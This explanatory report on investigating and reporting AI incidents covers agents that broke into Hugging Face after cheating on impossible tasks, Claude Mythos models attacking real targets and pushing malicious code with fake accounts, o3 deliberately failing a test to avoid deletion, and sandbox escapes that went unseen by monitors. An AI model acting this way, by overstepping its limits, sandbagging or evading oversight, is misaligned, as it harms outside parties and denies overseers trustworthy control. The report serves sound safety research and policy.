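The investigators could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person working full time more than 35 years.

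They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators picked passages to check by hand. Wijk and colleagues report that the analyzing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. This could make the attackers' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive.

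GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the others. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Even large misunderstandings can go unnoticed in this much material. Until their third visit, the investigators thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a project phase. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the board's most important organiser.

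Investigators can estimate how common this kind of error is by checking a random sample of the AI's factual claims by hand. If 5 of 50 claims are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 22%. They can also have a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis without seeing the first result. Agreement would be reassuring, although different models can misread something in the same way.

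### Testing rival causes

A complete and genuine timeline may still fit several explanations. Suppose an airline's chatbot starts inventing more refund rules in a week when the developer updated the model and the airline rewrote its policy page. Either change could be responsible. The operator can take 400 conversations from that week and replay them under every combination of model and page. With invented figures, the number of conversations with a false rule might be:

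| | Old policy page | New policy page |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 (0.5%) | 4 (1%) |
| New model | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (6%) |

Neither change does much alone, but together they raise the rate to 6%. An operator who reversed only one of them would see the errors almost disappear and blame that change, missing the other's part in the fault. Restoring either the old model or the old page would stop most of the errors, so the choice depends on which is easier to restore and which is more likely to cause trouble elsewhere.

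The same method works for an agent. The investigator restarts it from the transcript just before the decisive step, changes one fact and sees what it does. Because agents vary from run to run, a single rerun proves little. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, about 15 reruns of each version are enough to distinguish an 80% rate of harmful action from a 30% rate, but distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290.

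The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI did not give them access to it and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. They could still rule out some simple explanations from the records. The task instructions clearly specified which weakness each agent should use and warned that other approaches would fail, so vague instructions were not the cause. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built this model to comply with every request or to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

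Several other explanations remain, and more than one may be right.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one | Repeat the runs with solvable tasks only |
| Contact between agents | They reached results together that none would have reached alone | Repeat the runs with working isolation |
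| Long runs | Some agents could work for days and organise others | Repeat the runs with smaller budgets |
| Training to cooperate | An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases | Train a version without this and compare |
| A trait of the main model | It supplied about 95% of the attackers | Give another model the same tasks in equal numbers |

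The evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. If this had made no difference, only about 30–40% of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat would have had impossible tasks, but the investigators found that most of them did. An impossible task explains why an agent would want to cheat, but not why hundreds of agents attacked another company after writing that this was outside their task and unethical.

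The 95% is much weaker evidence about the main model than it looks, because it doesn't account for how many agents OpenAI launched with each model. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents with the main model as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two could have been equally likely to attack.

Repeating the whole experiment would be expensive and would add only one observation, because 1,200 agents sharing a message board influence each other. The board might never appear in a second run. A cheaper test would place single agents in a sealed environment with a saved copy of the board and vary one feature at a time, such as whether the agent's own task is solvable. This could show what makes an agent join an attack, but not how such a group first forms.

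According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation requires independent researchers to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For the deepest questions, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

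### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out other questions from METR's list, including all those about where the behaviour came from.

| Question | What the investigation supports |
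|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Established for 7–13 July, with small gaps |
| What reasons did they give? | Established as a record of what they wrote |
| Did they coordinate? | Established |
| Did the test contribute? | Well supported, without an experiment |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Out of scope |
| Would the agents have done something worse? | Out of scope |
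| Will OpenAI's fixes work? | Out of scope |

The evidence of coordination is particularly good because it does not depend on interpreting motives. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Given the sample size, the true share is likely between about 15% and 49%.

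The agents wrote that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked because they expected it to check how they had obtained their flags. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Their written reasoning is the best available evidence of why they acted, but it may be incomplete.

A METR report published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Neither figure can establish whether these cases had the same cause.

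According to CyberScoop, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to investigate incidents, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. There is considerable evidence for a related objection, that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period, supplied all the data and the model that analysed it, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

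Wijk and colleagues partly concede the criticism. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions on the questions in scope. They took no payment beyond the computing credits. They also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out. When they complained that the early data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more.

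The terms seem to have limited what the investigators could ask more than they distorted what the investigators found. Their account of the motive differs from OpenAI's first one, and they describe the weaknesses of their evidence at length. A cybersecurity firm would probably have been better at establishing how far the break-in went, which was also out of scope. But it would have faced the same limits if OpenAI had set the same dates and questions, and it might have known less about interpreting a model's reasoning.

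### When a company investigates itself

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own models' break-ins had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic could test causes by experiment because it could run the models and change their surroundings, but outsiders had to trust its choice of experiments and its account of the results.

The incident had two main possible explanations. The misconfiguration could have led a model to mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Alternatively, the models could have been misaligned, meaning here that they pursued the task in a way their developer would reject, despite evidence that the company was real. The transcripts alone could not show which explanation was correct, because a model that is honestly mistaken and one that ignores inconvenient evidence may take the same actions and both write that the target is simulated.

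Changing the evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. An honestly mistaken model should stop once it has clear signs that the target is real, while a reckless one may find a new reason to continue. Anthropic tested for this difference by altering the evidence in its reruns, which is why the results could lead the company to shift from blaming operational failures in July to blaming the models' recklessness in September.

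The misconfiguration was still a cause. If the connection had been closed, the models could not have harmed an outside company, however recklessly they behaved. As with the chatbot and its policy page, the harm required both the misconfiguration and the models' behavior. But Anthropic was right to give the misalignment more weight in September than in July, because closing the connection fixes only one test environment, and a reckless model may behave the same way wherever it next has access to something valuable.

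In Anthropic's simulation of the scenario, two newer models acted harmfully much less often than Claude Mythos 5, which supports this view. The harmful actions that remained are harder to interpret because the newer models had recognised the simulation before taking them, and may have been willing to attack a simulation but not a real company.

A company's investigation of itself is most credible when the result goes against its interests. Anthropic replaced a mild explanation with a more damaging one, which it had little reason to do unless the evidence supported it. Its claim to have found every serious case is less credible, because it benefits from reporting few cases and nobody else can search the transcripts. METR's involvement had already revealed that the first search left out some transcripts.

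Companies could combine the strengths of both investigations. Outside researchers could choose which transcripts to rerun and what to change, and write down in advance what result they would expect under each explanation. The company could run the models on its own computers. This arrangement would protect the company's trade secrets and prevent it from reporting only the reruns that suited it.

### Fixing the cause and resuming

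When several causes were necessary for an incident, removing any one of them would have prevented it. The quickest fix is usually to change the AI system's environment. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by isolating its agents properly, even without knowing why they were so willing to cooperate. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped too, but agents also encounter impossible tasks in ordinary work, such as when a file is missing or a website is down.

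Developers should test changes to an agent's surroundings separately from changes to the model. Tests of the surroundings should check whether an agent that tries to get out can do so. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They advise using AI systems for these attacks only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems.

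After retraining a model, the developer needs to check whether it still attempts the harmful action. Suppose the model did so in 80% of reruns before retraining and in none of 20 afterwards. It has clearly improved, but its true rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would take about 300 reruns with no harmful attempts, and these would cover only situations like the original one. The developer therefore also needs to test the model in new scenarios that were not used in retraining.

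The team whose deadline depends on resuming a project should not be the one to decide whether to resume it. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to do almost exactly that, because people cannot keep up with the volume of data.

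Much of the procedure remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people in May, two months before the attack. Its topics for further work include evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

Sometimes a developer has to decide whether to resume before anyone knows the cause. No published experiment explains why OpenAI's research model joined the attack so readily. Until one does, it is safest to assume that the model would do so again, and its containment has to hold even if it tries.

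## Testing capabilities alongside field evidence

To contain a model that might try to escape, a developer has to know what the model can do. Incidents show only a minimum level of capability, so developers also run capability evaluations. Success in an evaluation is much stronger evidence that a model can do something than failure is that it can't.

### Success and failure as evidence

A model that breaks into a test server has shown a skill it cannot fake, and it can break into similar servers given the same tools, time and number of attempts. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, misread a badly worded request, run out of time or failed on purpose.

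Testers still have to check how a model succeeded, because some models cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. If a similar attempt produced the right answer, the score would overstate the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some.

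A success also applies only to the conditions of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version without safeguards scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to fall within the range for one of the company's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top to be distinguished. That is a fair judgment about persuading real people, but the question remains open until someone builds a harder test.

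### Making the model try

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers tried at least as hard to make it succeed as a determined user would. They can use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and then add tools, reword the request, allow more time or train the model on similar tasks.

Whether a test reveals a capability depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes 150 has a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help the user most when success is easy to recognise, such as when a program either breaks into a server or doesn't. In a biology laboratory, it may take weeks to discover that an answer was wrong.

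Refusals can also hide a model's ability. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, describes a test in which models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered the figure to about 16%. AISI was right to exclude refusals from its measure of ability, because a user who found a way around them would have a model that succeeds at the 45% rate.

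Good elicitation takes time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on the people who test advanced models. Anyone who relies on a negative result should therefore ask which version the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, what tools it had and how many attempts they made.

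### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which the o3 model took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

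The note gave o3 a reason to fail, so the experiment does not show that models underperform without one. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's December 2025 conclusion that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1.

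These negative findings depend on how well researchers can detect sandbagging, which is easiest when the model writes down its plan. Models may do this less often in future. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve six-minute problems this way. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning might also be able to fail deliberately without writing anything that reveals it. Testers can look for this by comparing the model's score with its scores on related tasks, or by training it briefly on similar questions and checking whether its score rises by more than so little training should explain.

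### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it measures propensity rather than ability.

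The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was convinced or changed its behaviour as a result. Even so, such suspicion could greatly weaken the evidence from a good test result. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 test episodes, but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the rule of three puts its rate of harmful action at 0.3% at most. If suspicion alone was enough to make it behave well, only the other 40 episodes are evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, and its rate of harmful action in that situation could be as high as 7%.

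Overseers therefore need to know how much suspicion of a test changes the model's behaviour, and how often the model has that suspicion in real use. If it suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work too, the test might be a fairly good guide to that work. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect for Mythos 5.2. The company's analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but did not establish whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Running the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test would help measure the effect.

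In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No one was harmed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better in later tests. They disagree on whether the models improved because of better training or because they were better at recognising tests.

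Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

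| Test result | What it supports | Effect of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes a dangerous task | It has the ability under those conditions | Almost none |
| The model fails a dangerous task | Little, unless elicitation was strong | Serious if the model has a reason to underperform |
| The model behaves badly | It has some tendency to do so | Some: it may have thought that nobody would be hurt |
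| The model behaves well | It behaves well in tests like this one | Serious: it may behave differently elsewhere |

### A trial with novices

Even a well-elicited success may be weak evidence of what people can do with a model's help. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience.

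The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

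The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggests that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely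 than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these users and models.

The trial measured what beginners gained from the models after four hours of training, which may be much less than the models could give. Two in five participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

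The result is also old for this field. Most of the models came out before July 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Incorrect DNA sequences from the models were a common obstacle, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make far fewer such errors. The trial remains the best public evidence that a high benchmark score can overstate practical help, but it cannot show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

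### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In September the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

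Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of an exercise in which teams with relevant expertise used the model on difficult research problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare-earth elements.

| Result | For or against reaching CB-2 |
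|---|---|
| Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | For |
| 27 of 32 participants thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model | For |
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Against |
| The model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered | Against |

Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computation but had subtle, widespread failures of judgement. Judgement is much of what a rare expert contributes, so a model can save a team nearly three weeks of work without being able to replace its best scientist. Anthropic's conclusion therefore fits a finding below CB-2.

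The evidence has two weaknesses. The figures for time saved are opinions about what would have happened without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues used a control group to measure this. More importantly, the finding rests on a failure, so it depends on elicitation. The teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, and Anthropic did not necessarily attribute these problems to the model's own ability. Better tools might raise the scores without any change to the model.

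Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would detect a sudden leap before it happened. Each new model does a little better, and at some point someone may find a way around the remaining weaknesses. Mowshowitz also asks what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a strong objection, because if nobody sets the score beforehand, a series of small increases can each look acceptable. Anthropic could reduce the problem by stating before the next exercise what result, such as a particular feasibility score, would lead it to assume that a model had reached CB-2.

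A company can also add protections before a test shows whether they are needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against weapons-related help as a precaution, because its evaluation results had been improving. Hong and colleagues' participants later used Opus 4 without its classifiers, but the interval around the result was too wide to show whether the precaution was needed.

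### Why neither kind of evidence can replace the other

A biology test can still be necessary after months without known misuse. If only four users have tried to get help with a weapon, and all four gave up because they had no laboratory, the record will be clean however capable the model is, and the next user may have a laboratory.

The record may also come from monitoring that wasn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The lack of alerts from these classifiers during that period was not evidence that the conversations were harmless.

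In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse, which included cases of worrying biological research. According to WDBO, an American radio station, the only case involving the newer Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The newer models' stricter safeguards may be working, or people may have had less time to misuse these models or hidden their misuse better. The scarcity of cases is not evidence that the newer models are less capable, and Anthropic's own tests found that they are more capable.

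Nor can a capability test replace field evidence, because it measures only one of the quantities that determine how much harm occurs:

harmful events = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then succeed × share who go on to cause harm

Suppose a test finds that 20% of users succeed at a dangerous task when there are no safeguards. If 50 people attempt the task in a year, 10% get past the safeguards, and everyone who succeeds causes harm, there will be one harmful event. If 5,000 people attempt it, there will be 100. The test result is the same in both cases. The 20% also may not hold for real users, who differ from the people in the test.

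### When to test again

A test result describes how a particular model performs with particular tools and users. It needs rechecking if any of these changes, or if something happens in deployment that seemed unlikely given the result.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Training may have added abilities or changed behaviour | The tests closest to a threshold, then the full set before a major release |
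| New tools | The model may now be able to do a step that used to stop it | Tasks that failed at that step |
| New users | They may have more skill, or access with fewer safeguards | Tests with people of similar skill and the same access |
| A contradictory incident | The earlier test missed a situation or an ability | The incident, recreated with variations |

A model can change even during its release process. METR (2026) recorded its findings on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before the release, on 23 September. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. If training continued after the snapshot, someone would have to repeat at least part of the test on the final version to check whether the finding still held.

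It is easy to overlook that a model has gained new users when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones, and Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes that grant this access. A test of Fable with beginners would be a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with Mythos.

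An incident should prompt a new test even if it caused no damage. After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Tests run before an incident may not have covered the behaviour involved, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Some changes in a model's capabilities are unannounced, such as when users discover a better way to prompt it. AISI suggests that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a system's life. A fixed schedule would catch changes that nobody thought to treat as a reason to test, but a developer that has just given the model a new tool shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test.

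### Combining a positive test with a clean record

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. In a test that elicited its capabilities well and ran without safeguards, the agent produced working attacks on 12 of 40 software flaws. Over three months of public use, a monitor checked all 10 million sessions and found no one using the agent for an attack. The company proposes to drop its restrictions on security work.

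The company's overseer first asks how good the monitor is, so the company plants 20 disguised attack sessions. The monitor catches four. That suggests a detection rate of about 20%, but with so few planted sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The clean record is compatible with up to 15 real attack sessions if the rate is 20%, and with about 50 if it is 6%.

The overseer can also calculate how much the clean record should change an earlier estimate. Suppose that before seeing the record, the overseer thought there was a 50% chance of no attack sessions and a 50% chance of three. A monitor with a 20% detection rate would miss all three 51% of the time (0.8³), so the clean record lowers the probability of three attacks only from 50% to 34%. With a 90% detection rate, the probability would have fallen to 0.1%.

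The agent can produce working attacks when its safeguards are off, and three months without reported incidents do not remove that ability. But the test does not establish that anyone has used this ability, or that an ordinary customer could get past the safeguards. The evidence would not justify the company in claiming that misuse does not happen, or a critic in claiming that the agent has already caused harm.

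The overseer should keep the restrictions for now, because the model's ability is well established and the evidence that users aren't exploiting it is weak. Two kinds of evidence could change that decision. Skilled testers could try to obtain the same attacks from the public version, which would measure how well the safeguards block them. The company could also improve its monitor and run it again over the stored sessions. If it then caught 90 of 100 new planted cases and still found no real ones, the record would be compatible with at most about three attack sessions instead of 15. If the testers got past the safeguards easily, however, even that record would be a poor reason to lift the restrictions, because users might try harder in the next three months.

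## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

After confirming an incident, a developer has to work out whether any law requires it to tell a government, and how soon. This depends mostly on what harm followed, and much less on how the AI system behaved. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's law on advanced AI did not require a report. EU law could require one if triage software ranks a single patient too low and that patient is seriously harmed as a result.

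### Who must report what

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients. Article 73 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report serious incidents. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

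Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague.

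The other duty, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days. Specific deadlines appear in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply.

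In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of "frontier" models, those that took the most computing power to train. All three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
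2. A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

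| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The model's developer | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| Harm threshold | One of the four results in Article 3(49) | The same; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for deception | As in California |
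| Causal link | Direct or indirect; a reasonable likelihood is enough | Direct or indirect | The harm must result from the event; deception needs no harm | As in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Under the Code, 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
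| Recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); urgent warnings go to an authority such as the police | The state |
| Testing before release | Exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions | Disputed | Counts, apart from the exception for deception | As in California |
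| Internal use | Counts if the provider puts the system into service for its own use | Disputed for models never released | Counts | As in California |

The deadlines start at different moments. The text in RGPD's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days, counted from when the provider learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

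The reports also differ greatly in detail. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Under the Code, a developer must include much more, such as the chain of events, its response and an analysis of the cause. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, adds that reports should include relevant near-miss data. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, but a serious incident can reveal earlier near misses.

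California has a second reporting channel, which covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the rule). A developer could use the summary to describe a worrying event that falls short of a critical safety incident, but only if it has assessed the risk involved.

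An organisation attacked by an AI agent may have its own reporting deadlines. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that EU and UK data protection law requires notification of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, whether or not the attacker was human. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. One incident can therefore trigger several deadlines at two companies, and the victim's may start running first.

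### Which duties apply now

In December 2026 some of these duties are in force and others are not.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting by developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The beginning of 2027 |
| Main EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
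| Main EU duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates are new. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The omnibus left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

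The delay's effect on Article 73 is less clear. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it could have applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it makes little sense to enforce it before the rules for those systems take effect. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates for providers' obligations generally, without an exception for reporting. The better reading is probably that the delay covers Article 73 too. A provider that learns of a death before December 2027 would still be wise to report it, because making an unnecessary report is a much smaller problem than failing to make a required one.

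The guidance on Article 73 is also unsettled. The European Commission (2025) published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The draft shows how the Commission reads the law, but providers should check for a final version before relying on the draft's examples. The draft expressly excludes the duty in Article 55, for which the Commission has issued a separate template.

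*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and according to Hoefer it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this. California's SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate federal rules or guidance whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow those instead.

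### Applying the rules to three events

The table below applies these laws to the Hugging Face breach, the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, and a hypothetical error by hospital triage software.

| | Hugging Face breach | False police tip | Triage error that seriously harms a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | No | Yes, once the duty applies |
| EU, general-purpose models | OpenAI reported it, but the duty is disputed | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if the software runs on such a model |
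| California | No, according to state officials | No | No |
| New York and Illinois from 2027 | Uncertain, as in California | No | No |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | A control incident | Possibly a control incident | Not without a breach of the operator's limits |

### The Hugging Face breach in California

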